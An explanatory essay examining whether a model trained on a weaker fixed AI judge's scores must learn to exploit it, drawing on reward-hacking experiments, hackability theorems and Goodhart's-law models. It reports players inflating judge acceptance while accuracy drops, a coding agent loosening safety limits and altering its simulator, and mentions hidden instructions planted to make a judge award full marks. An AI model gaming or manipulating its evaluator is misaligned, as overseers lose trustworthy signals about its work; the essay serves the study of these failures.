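# Is exploitation of a weaker AI judge unavoidable beyond some capability gap?

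## What the claim says

Developers increasingly train language models on scores from other language models. One model (the player) writes answers, another (the judge) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. Research papers usually call the player the policy, and the judge a reward model, referee or verifier. Exploitation of the judge, or reward hacking, is a training failure in which the player earns higher scores through the judge's errors rather than through better answers. The judge is sometimes less capable than the player, and one argument is that a strong enough player must then find and use the judge's errors.

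The argument about weak judges concerns only learned rewards, but the term "reward hacking" is broader. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, also uses it for gaming software tests and tampering with the environment in which a program runs, and advises against pooling the rates of these with those for learned rewards.

### The training loop

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school arithmetic problems. The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. Each step had four parts:

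1. The player received 8 problems and wrote 8 answers to each.
2. The judge received each answer with its problem, but without the correct solution, and a prompt asking whether the final answer was correct. The score rose with the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" in the judge's output.
3. For each problem, the algorithm subtracted the average of the eight scores from every score and divided the result by their standard deviation.
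4. The algorithm adjusted the player's weights so that answers with above-average scores became more probable and answers with below-average scores less probable.

Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps. The judge's weights stayed the same throughout, which makes it a fixed judge.

This loop never uses an answer's true quality, meaning its worth by the standard the developers want the judge to apply. If the judge scores a wrong answer above a right one, the update moves the player towards the wrong one, just as a correct ranking would have moved it away. The update depends only on differences in score, so if all eight answers get the same score, the update for that problem is zero.

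Tasks without a single right answer need a different scoring method. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes one in which the judge marks each criterion in a rubric true or false. The score is the total weight of the criteria marked true, divided by the total of the positive weights. An answer that earns 6 of 10 possible points scores 0.6, whether or not the judge's verdicts are right.

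Developers use judges because many tasks have no answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), give the examples of summarizing long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. They note that if a task had an answer key, developers would train on that instead. The judge is often weaker because a developer training a new model already has the previous one, and Kenton and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, expect this arrangement to be natural for future systems. They imitated it with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class player and a smaller fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Smaller judges also appear in work unrelated to oversight. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reward design for open-ended chat, used judges built on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters to train a player of 8 billion.

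### The argument

The case for unavoidable exploitation rests on four premises.

1. The judge has errors: it gives some bad answers high scores.
2. Strong selection on the score ends up on those errors.
3. A wider capability gap, meaning a larger lead of the player over the judge in ability on the task, puts more of the errors within the player's reach.
4. Nothing in the training stops this.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI published an early version of the argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). FAR.AI observed that most proposals for making a powerful AI system safe use helper models to train or check it, and that current machine learning systems are vulnerable to attack. It distinguished the main system's ability to exploit a helper, which depends on computing power and knowledge of the helper, from its incentive to do so, which depends on what training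 rewards. The incentive is high wherever the helper's output is itself the reward. The main system need not scheme or even represent the helper, because the "adversary" can be stochastic gradient descent, the routine procedure that adjusts a model's weights.

The claim about selection rests on simple statistics. Suppose a judge badly overrates one answer in a hundred, and an overrated answer always outscores an ordinary one. A random answer has a 1% chance of being overrated, but the highest-scoring of a hundred independent answers has a 63% chance, because it is overrated whenever at least one of the hundred is. Akhbari (2026) calls this effect the "overfitting tax" in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it.

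However, a judge's error does no harm if the player never triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a test with a judge designed to accept every answer without a boxed final result. In one run, exploitation began at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another run, the judge had the same flaw, but the experimenters had not seeded the player with this pattern. That player produced 5 such answers in 76,800 samples, and no exploitation followed.

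The premise about reach brings in the capability gap. Kenton and colleagues state that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the player. Wang calls this the "gap account" and contrasts it with a "judge account", on which the judge's own quality determines how fast and how far exploitation goes, whoever the player is. Without the premise about the gap, the other three would still imply exploitation, but by strong and weak players alike, so there would be no threshold.

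The last premise describes a training setup, and developers can make it false. They can penalize the player for moving far from its starting point, retrain the judge as training goes on, add a critic, or stop early. Wang's runs did not include the penalty. Stopping early requires someone to know when true quality has peaked, and Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can observe this directly on the tasks that need a judge.

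### Three things "exploitation" can mean

On the weakest reading, exploitation means that training rewards some errors. One of Wang's players, asked to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures, set out every step correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored this answer 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the threshold for acceptance. Any imperfect judge will sometimes accept wrong answers, even before training, so *Which Loopholes Get Found?* counts only the rise in such errors from their starting level.

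A stronger reading of the claim requires the score to rise while the answers get no better. The same 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.66 of the 1.5-billion-parameter player's test answers at the start and 0.78 after 150 training steps, while the player's accuracy began and ended at 0.61. In a control run, Wang replaced the judge with the answer key and kept the rest of the training setup. The same player's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so it still had room to improve.

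The strongest reading of the claim is that exploiting the judge makes the player's answers worse than they were at the start. With a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, acceptance of one player's answers rose from 0.78 to 0.99 while their accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.43. In the worst case, with the smaller player and a judge of 1 billion parameters, acceptance reached 1.00 and accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02. Both judges were at least as large as the players they scored.

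Overoptimization is a related term for the stage of training at which an imperfect score still rises while true quality falls. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), which studied this effect. A player can be well into that stage and still be better than it was when training began. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the player trained on the judge's verdicts alone improved for much of the run, from a little below 66% accuracy to about 73%, before it declined.

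A formal definition due to Skalse and colleagues (2022), which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is broader than it looks. Write S(p) for a player's expected score and Q(p) for its expected true quality. The pair S and Q is hackable, relative to a set of players, if the set contains some p and p′ with

S(p) > S(p′) and Q(p) < Q(p′).

The definition requires only that two such players exist, even if training never leads from one to the other. Whether a pair is hackable therefore depends on which players the set contains. If the set contains only the starting player and the trained one, and training raised the score, then a pair is hackable exactly when quality fell below its starting level.

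### Three things "unavoidable" can mean

The strongest claim is that exploitation happens with every possible judge. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, come close to it when they call reward hacking a "structural inevitability". In their model, quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the player divides a limited amount of effort among them all. The player is driven partly by the evaluation and partly by the true objective. They prove that the player puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out, and that total quality is lower than the same total effort could achieve.

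To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, each yields the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. An even split gives the highest total yield, 1.414. If the player gives the unmeasured dimension half the weight of the measured one, it spends 0.8 on the measured dimension and 0.2 on the other, and the total falls to 1.342, a loss of about 5%. The theorem compares the player with an ideal, not with its starting point, so it is consistent with training that improves the player a great deal. It also contains no capability gap. Wang and Huang separately conjecture that beyond some capability threshold, a system begins to degrade the evaluation itself.

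A more modest claim is that exploitation happens by default under ordinary training, unless somebody takes effective measures against it. FAR.AI's essay is consistent with this claim. It gives a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. Solving it here means that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These are subjective guesses from 2023, but they show that the essay's writers did not think a robust judge was impossible.

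Another claim is that exploitation becomes certain in the limit, as optimization continues without end. This can be true but matter little in practice. In the example of the hundred answers, any error rate above zero eventually produces an overrated winner as the number of answers grows. But if the player hits the error only 5 times in 76,800 samples, the best of a hundred answers is overrated in about 0.65% of cases, and getting back to 63% takes about 15,000 answers. How soon exploitation becomes likely depends on the particular judge, player and training run.

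These readings combine into claims of different strength. It is close to a truism that, in the limit, some errors earn rewards. The claim that answer quality falls below its starting level with every possible judge is very strong, and none of these works proves it. Between these extremes, the question worth debating is whether, beyond some capability gap, training against a fixed judge by default raises the score without improving the answers, or while making them worse.

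### Capability gap and optimization pressure

The capability gap is the difference in ability between the two models, while optimization pressure is how hard training pushes the score up. The two can vary independently. For example, a weak player can go through thousands of updates against a strong judge, and a strong player can have a weak judge pick the better of two drafts and never train on the result.

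Wang calculates the gap from the judge's AUC and the player's accuracy, both measured before training. The AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Wang converts both numbers to log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), and subtracts the player's value from the judge's. For the smaller player (accuracy 0.33) and a judge with an AUC of 0.844, the result is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40 in the judge's favour, or a gap of −2.40 if the player's lead counts as positive.

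A common measure of pressure is the KL divergence between the trained player and the original one. It is the average, over answers the trained player writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become since the start, and its unit is the nat. An untrained player has a divergence of 0, and at 10 nats the typical answer has become roughly 22,000 times more probable.

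The capability gap between player and judge is easy to confuse with the player's distance from its starting point, because the two often grow together. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the player began slightly less capable than the judge and overtook it during training. Both quantities had grown by the time accuracy declined, so the accuracy curve alone is not enough to determine which was responsible.

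### How much there is to exploit

For tasks on which answers are simply right or wrong and the judge simply accepts or rejects them, an accounting identity ties the score to the truth. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses it to analyse language models trained on their own verdicts. Let A be the player's accuracy, T the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts) and F the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). The share of all answers that the judge accepts is then

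P = A × T + (1 − A) × F.

Before this training, one of Zhou's models had A = 0.209, T = 0.964 and F = 0.651. Out of 1,000 answers, 209 are correct, and the judge accepts about 201 of those. It also accepts about 515 of the 791 wrong answers. In total it accepts about 716 answers, so P = 0.716, although only about a fifth of the answers are correct.

Subtracting A from both sides gives the excess of acceptance over accuracy:

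P − A = (1 − A) × F − A × (1 − T).

The excess, P − A, equals the share of answers that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are correct but rejected. It is at most 1 − A, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers. In the example, the excess is 0.507 and the maximum is 0.791. If a player is right 95% of the time, the excess is at most 0.05, however poor the judge.

The identity also shows how much acceptance rises with accuracy and with the false-positive rate. One more percentage point of accuracy adds T − F, here 0.31 points. One more point on the false-positive rate adds 1 − A, here 0.79 points, so making wrong answers more convincing raises acceptance about two and a half times as much as getting more answers right. At 95% accuracy, with T and F unchanged, a point of accuracy still adds 0.31 points, but a point on the false-positive rate adds only 0.05. The identity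 doesn't show which of the two is easier to learn.

F is a rate over the wrong answers that a particular player writes, so it can change when the player starts writing different ones, even if the judge stays fixed. Against one of Wang's fixed judges, with the acceptance threshold held constant, the smaller player's false-positive rate rose from 0.27 before training to 0.86 in steps 101 to 150. If training lowers accuracy, the ceiling of 1 − A also rises, and a player that began with little room for exploitation gains more.

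The bound complicates the premise about the gap, because a player may be far ahead of its judge by almost always getting the task right, which leaves few wrong answers for the judge to accept. A wide gap is dangerous only if the player is working on problems it still often gets wrong.

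## Whether an imperfect judge must contain errors worth exploiting

The first premise of the argument is that the judge gives some bad answers high scores. Experiments can confirm this for a particular judge, as Wang's did, but they can't settle whether a developer could build an imperfect judge that is still safe to train against. Several theorems show that almost every imperfect score has errors in a weak sense, and that a score can be accurate on average even if a terrible answer gets the highest score. None of them shows that training will find such an answer.

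### Almost every imperfect score is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proved the basic result. As before, score and true quality are hackable if some player in a given set outscores another but has lower true quality. A measure is trivial if it gives every player the same value, and two measures are equivalent if they rank all players in the same order. The theorem applies when the set of players contains an open set, meaning that it includes some player together with every player that results from small enough changes to that player's probabilities. Any two non-trivial measures are then either hackable or equivalent.

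A judge can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true values 3, 2 and 1, and the judge scores them 3, 2.5 and 1. A player that writes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has an average quality of 2.2 and an average score of 2.2. A player that always writes B has a quality of 2 and a score of 2.5. Moving from the first player to the second raises the score but lowers the quality.

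The proof is short if players can mix two strategies by choosing one at random and sticking to it. If score and quality are not hackable, some player is best by both measures and some player is worst by both. Mixing these two players can produce any score or quality in between. Any other player therefore equals one such mixture in score and one in quality. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the player on one measure and loses to it on the other, which is a hack. So the two mixtures must be the same for every player, which means score and quality rank all players alike.

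*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a different proof, which also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment. It shows that unless two measures are equivalent, a small adjustment to some player would make it better on one measure and worse on the other.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only good players, meaning the set of all players whose score is within some margin of the maximum. In a later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse adds that it also applies to the set of players close enough to a given starting player.

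Finite sets of players are an exception. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three equally valuable rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, to clean. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable over the robot's eight plans. It gives no credit for cleaning the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

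According to the original theorem on finite sets, some non-trivial, non-equivalent and unhackable score exists whenever the set contains at least two players that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding the requirement that the players' visit counts, which record how often each player takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on a line. With only two players, the visit counts always lie on a line, and any score ranks the players correctly, ranks them the wrong way round or ties them. A non-trivial score is therefore either equivalent to the truth or hackable.

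The exception is of little practical use, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The score that ignores the kitchen rates this plan 0.5 and a plan to clean only the kitchen 0, although their true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse adds in a summary that the unhackable scores in the finite case are essentially slight alterations of the true reward, so the result is unlikely to help much.

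However, the theorem does not directly apply to real language models. Fully describing how a player writes answers of up to 100 words, from a vocabulary of 100,000, requires separate probabilities for each of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible beginnings of an answer. A network with a trillion adjustable weights can produce only a thin slice of the possible combinations of these probabilities, and that slice contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite sets of this kind sometimes allow unhackable scores and sometimes do not. Their results therefore do not rule out an imperfect but unhackable judge for a particular network, though there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one.

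### A hackable score can still pick the best answer

Suppose the same three answers, A, B and C, have true values 3, 2 and 1, and the judge scores them 3, 1 and 2. Moving from B to C raises the score from 1 to 2 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1, so this is a hack. But A has both the highest score and the highest true value, so a player that maximizes the score still ends up with the best answer.

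The error affects only a player that can't write A, which switches from B to the worse answer C. If the player later becomes able to write A, the judge rewards it for switching to A, the best answer. In this case greater ability ends the exploitation, contrary to the argument about capability gaps.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the older definition too restrictive and argue that a good definition must set a level of true quality below which hacking has occurred. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* restates their definition, the score must correlate with true quality on a reference player's answers, and it is hackable if the player with the highest possible score has lower true quality than the reference player. Suppose the reference player writes A, B and C equally often. Its true quality is 2, and the correlation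 between the scores (3, 1, 2) and the true values (3, 2, 1) is 0.5. The highest-scoring player always writes A and has a true quality of 3, so the judge is not hackable by this definition.

Maximizing a score that leaves out half of what matters can still lead to an improvement. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers two goods, x and y, with a true value of x + y and limited resources, so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximizing a score that counts only x pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25, for a true value well short of the best possible, about 6.64. That result is better than starting with 2 of each good, which is worth 4, but worse than starting with 3 of each, which is worth 6.

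Neth gives a condition under which maximizing such a score must eventually leave things worse than they were at the start. The condition is that the score omits some good that starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the starting state. It holds for the start worth 6 but not for the start worth 4. For judges, this means omitting a criterion from a rubric is most dangerous when the player already does well on it.

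### How much information a safe score needs

Hackability concerns only how a score ranks players. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how bad the top-ranked result can be, and proves a lower bound on the information a score must carry about true quality for a perfect optimizer to avoid catastrophe.

In their model, the developer assigns a score to every possible outcome before the player knows how its environment works. An outcome is everything that follows from the player's conduct. The player then learns how the environment works and chooses the conduct with the highest expected score. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software and earns its score by keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The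 agent therefore loosens the limits and modifies the simulator, which creates a serious risk of blackout.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with uninformed conduct and with skilled pursuit of an uninformed goal. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does no further harm, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes the output of a randomly initialized network might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary goal. The catastrophe threshold, t, lies between the value of the best uninformed conduct and a baseline, b, for skilled pursuit of an uninformed goal. The baseline is the average true value that results from the best such goal, plus half its standard deviation.

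The bound also depends on attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable player can bring it about if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome. If the expected true value is to reach t, the score must carry at least

I = (1/a) × [t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about true quality. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence, here in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and b.

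Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case that has infinitely many outcomes, each safe with some small probability, say 1%, independently of the others. Acting at random is safe more often than that, so it is better than skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal. Setting a to one quarter is equivalent to sorting the outcomes at random into four groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The developer doesn't know which, and the player will pick the highest-scoring outcome in the attainable group. For an even chance of safety, the highest-scoring outcomes of the four groups must be safe half the time on average, instead of 1% of the time. This takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or about 9.3 bits in all, because the score has to cover every group even though the player will use only one.

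With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 bits × 1,000,000, or 0.3 megabytes. That is roughly the size of a short novel in plain text, which is not an impossible demand. The result is very sensitive to attainability:

| Highest attainability | Minimum information | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | less than a byte |
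| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits | 0.3 kilobytes |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion bits | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 0.3 terabytes |

The baseline matters much less. Lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million raises the factor of 2.3 bits only to about 9.

A human choice between two answers supplies at most one bit of information. If a judge learned about true quality only from such choices, it would need at least 2.3 million of them at an attainability of one in a million, and at least 2.3 billion at one in a billion. But developers usually build judges on language models trained on large amounts of text, much of it about what people value. Nobody knows how many useful bits this text supplies.

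Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be too demanding to meet in practice. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. However, the formula measures the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, not the bits needed to describe it. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, however long its description. For the factor in brackets to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. They could be that rare if most possible outcomes are meaningless disorder, but that is an extra assumption.

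### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. But real judges are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known classes. Outcomes in the same class share a true value, and the values of different classes are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a becomes the highest attainability of any class.

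Whether this helps depends on how attainability varies within a class. Suppose each class contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, at least one outcome in the class is attainable about 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 3.7 bits. If the outcomes in a class are either all attainable or all unattainable, the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, which favours the larger figure, but they offer this as a natural expectation and have not measured it.

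The theorem is about outcomes, and many judges read only answers. If the outcome is the text of an answer to one known question, a capable player can write any text, so attainability is 1 and the bound is 2.3 bits. If the player faces one of a million equally likely questions, an outcome consists of a question and its answer. The player does not choose the question, so attainability is one in a million, and the bound is again 2.3 million bits, or 2.3 bits per question.

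That demand is reasonable if the questions are about a million unrelated facts, but far too high for arithmetic, because a judge that can add does not need a separate entry for every sum. All the correct answers form one class, which a capable player can always reach, so the bound returns to 2.3 bits. The theorem therefore creates the most difficulty for judges of varied, open-ended work with hard-to-foresee consequences, and very little for judges that apply a general rule.

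The model also assumes a perfect optimizer. It doesn't vary the player's capability, so it can't show how wide a capability gap must be before exploitation starts. Marklund and colleagues prove separately that a suitably limited player can do better than uninformed conduct. The score is fixed in advance, which matches a fixed judge, and they suggest that updating it during training might avoid the bound. The bound is a minimum, so a judge that carries enough information to meet it may still be unsafe if it ranks the wrong outcome highest.

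### Average accuracy is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers cannot guarantee safety by testing a judge and keeping it only if its average accuracy is high. The paper calls a score catastrophic if optimizing it without limit drives true value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and the method of optimization.

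Suppose there are finitely many states of the world, each with a true value and a score between 0 and 1, and that no state has a true value of 1. A single scoring error can then be catastrophic. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. Letting both trains go straight has a true value of 0.9, the two options in which one train turns have values of 0.7 and 0.4, and turning both causes a crash, with a value of 0. A score that matches the true values of the first three options but gives the crash 1.0 makes the crash the agent's goal. With a million states, a score could be correct for 99.9999% of them and still contain such an error.

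The paper proves that if the state of the world varies continuously, any accuracy test of this kind, however strict, will pass some catastrophic score. The proof adds a narrow spike to the true value function at its worst point. The spike can be so thin that random testing almost never hits it, but a perfect optimizer still finds it.

Perfect answers offer some protection when scores have a maximum. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are perfect, and that true values take at least three levels. If the judge overrates a bad answer, that answer can at best tie with the perfect ones unless the judge also underrates all 100 of them. The score can therefore be catastrophic only if the judge makes at least 101 errors, a rate of 10.1%.

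Cross and colleagues also consider scores that include everything people care about but weigh it differently. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction entirely. How bad the result can get depends on the worst option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. The same could happen with a judge whose rubric lists every relevant criterion but gives some the wrong weights.

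A limit on the judge's largest error would limit the harm from exploitation. If the judge's score is within 0.05 of the true value for every possible answer, then true quality cannot fall by 0.1 or more on average when the expected score rises. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses similar arithmetic to show when an agent's errors about its environment cannot cause a large misranking. But such limits are hard to obtain. *Correlated Proxies* reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the score differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

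### Errors that exist and errors that training reaches

Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic scores exist, but caution that they have not shown such scores to be likely. They describe the score with the thin spike as not particularly natural, and expect most natural scores that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing which scores a training process tends to produce. They consider assuming that simpler scores are more likely, but a score's probability would then depend on the formal language used to measure simplicity.

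A real judge's errors can be widespread. Before training, one of Wang's judges accepted 27% of the smaller player's wrong answers. The first premise holds there without a theorem, and the player could hardly avoid the errors. At the other extreme, the unseeded player in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* hardly ever triggered its judge's flaw and never came to exploit it.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The claim about safety goes further than their theorem, as they partly acknowledge when they write in their discussion of limitations that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their example is a robot that learns to wash dishes. Its score would undervalue solving climate change, but this does not matter because the robot is very unlikely to come across a way to do it. They also cite experiments by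 Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

They suggest that later work should weight each misranking by the probability that training encounters it. Good behaviour that the judge scores low can also matter if it is simple enough for the player to learn early. Developers may then come to trust the judge before quality falls, as training moves on to answers that the judge scores higher.

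## Whether strong selection must end up on those errors

The second premise of the argument is that strong selection on the score ends up favoring answers the judge overrates. The example of the hundred answers supports this in one sense, because the winner is more likely to be overrated when more answers compete. But an overrated winner can still be better than an average answer. The argument holds only if the winner's true quality stops rising, or falls, as selection gets stronger. Whether that happens depends on the pattern of errors among the highest-scoring answers.

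### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimizing a measure can break its link with the goal. Each has a counterpart in training against a judge.

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for an imperfect score also selects for its noise. If a judge's scores vary a little at random, the top answer is usually a good one that also had some luck.
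- Extremal Goodhart: selection leads to unusual cases, where the link between score and goal no longer holds. A judge may have learned from short answers that longer is better, and then give its highest score to 5,000 words of repetition.
- Causal Goodhart: someone changes a feature that went along with quality but did not cause it. Well-researched answers tend to contain citations, so a judge may reward citations, and a player can add them to a badly researched answer.
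- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with different goals, breaks the link. A player might write text that manipulates the judge, such as a hidden instruction to give full marks.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable with any inexact measure. However, it only makes the score overstate quality, and answers with higher scores still tend to be better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. Causal Goodhart can waste the player's effort without making its answers worse.

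The argument about weak judges therefore depends mainly on the extremal and adversarial kinds, where higher scores can go with lower quality. *Embedded Agency* says extremal Goodhart is also harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. Both may get worse as the player becomes more capable, since a stronger player can produce more unusual answers and manipulate the judge more skilfully.

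Manheim and Garrabrant also count incentives that backfire as adversarial Goodhart. Their example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Training on a judge's score is an incentive of this type.

### Errors that are independent of quality

In the simplest model of a judge, the score is the true quality plus a random error that is independent of quality. Suppose both quality and error follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with score s then has an expected quality of s/2, and the other half of its score is, on average, error. Expected quality therefore keeps rising however strong the selection is, from 2 for an answer that scores 4 to 4 for one that scores 8.

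This result depends on how rare large errors are. A standard normal error exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ answers. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also symmetrical with a single peak, but an error that follows it exceeds 10 about once in 940 answers. The table compares the two cases, with quality following the standard normal distribution in both.

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, Student's t error |
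|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.04 |

With the second kind of error, quality peaks at a score of about 3.5 and then falls back towards 0, the average for unselected answers. A score of 100 is almost all error, because an error that large is rare but quality that high is practically impossible.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), proves two theorems about keeping only answers that score above a threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of quality and add some technical conditions on the shape of the tails. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the remaining answers returns to the original average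 as the threshold rises. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

"Catastrophic" overstates this result, which is a return to the original average quality. Under this model, selection above a threshold can never make the average answer worse than it was originally, because a better answer can pass with a smaller error in its favor and so is always at least as likely to pass. Independent errors can therefore produce overoptimization, but they can't explain Wang's worst run, in which accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02. Either the errors in that run depended on quality, or training did more than select among the player's original answers.

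El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model through the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring answers. In their weak version of Goodhart's law, this correlation approaches zero, so further selection is useless. In their strong version it becomes negative, so further selection does harm. They prove results for several combinations of distributions:

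- If quality and error are both normal, the correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly, and average quality keeps rising.
- If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, average quality rises to a plateau and stays there.
- If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common type of heavy tail, the correlation turns negative. Average quality rises and then drops.

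For power-law errors, they derive a rough limit on how selective one should be. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.99 over all answers, keeping less than the top 14% (about the best of seven answers) can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The formula comes from the limit of very small errors, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

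### What heavy tails imply for a KL penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty from the score that grows with the KL divergence between the trained player and the original one. They hope that a player close to the original will write the kind of answers the judge scores reliably. Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail. If the scores of the original player's answers are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL divergence above zero, some player reaches the target within that divergence.

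The proof works by making a few enormously overrated answers slightly more common. Suppose scores follow the Student's t distribution used above. The original player almost never writes an answer that scores above 1,000. A new player that writes such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original, raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.15 nats. If the new player instead writes answers that score above a million, once in 100,000 times, its average rises by at least as much, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly, so such a player can't be noticeably better than the original.

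Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the quality of the best player under the penalty grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit.

The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad players exist within any KL limit, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With an ordinary penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL divergence both keep growing, and that quality may grow with them. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL divergence. In their toy model, a player can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the judge and how extreme each exploit is. Once the score is large, the player gains more score by sacrificing quality to make its exploits more extreme than by exploiting less often.

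They also measured the tails of the scores from two reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random text looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to be useful. A player that wrote the best text from the search 1% of the time would have used 13.35 nats to raise its average score by about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors. A developer can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the score, although a cap distorts the score if real differences in quality are very large.

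### Errors that depend on quality

When an early version of these results appeared online, a reader objected that deliberate manipulation of a judge doesn't behave like independent noise. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals accurately, but if a proposal contains extremely clever psychological manipulation, the expert's opinion of it no longer reflects its quality at all. The errors are concentrated on proposals designed to cause them, and there is no particular reason to expect those proposals to be good.

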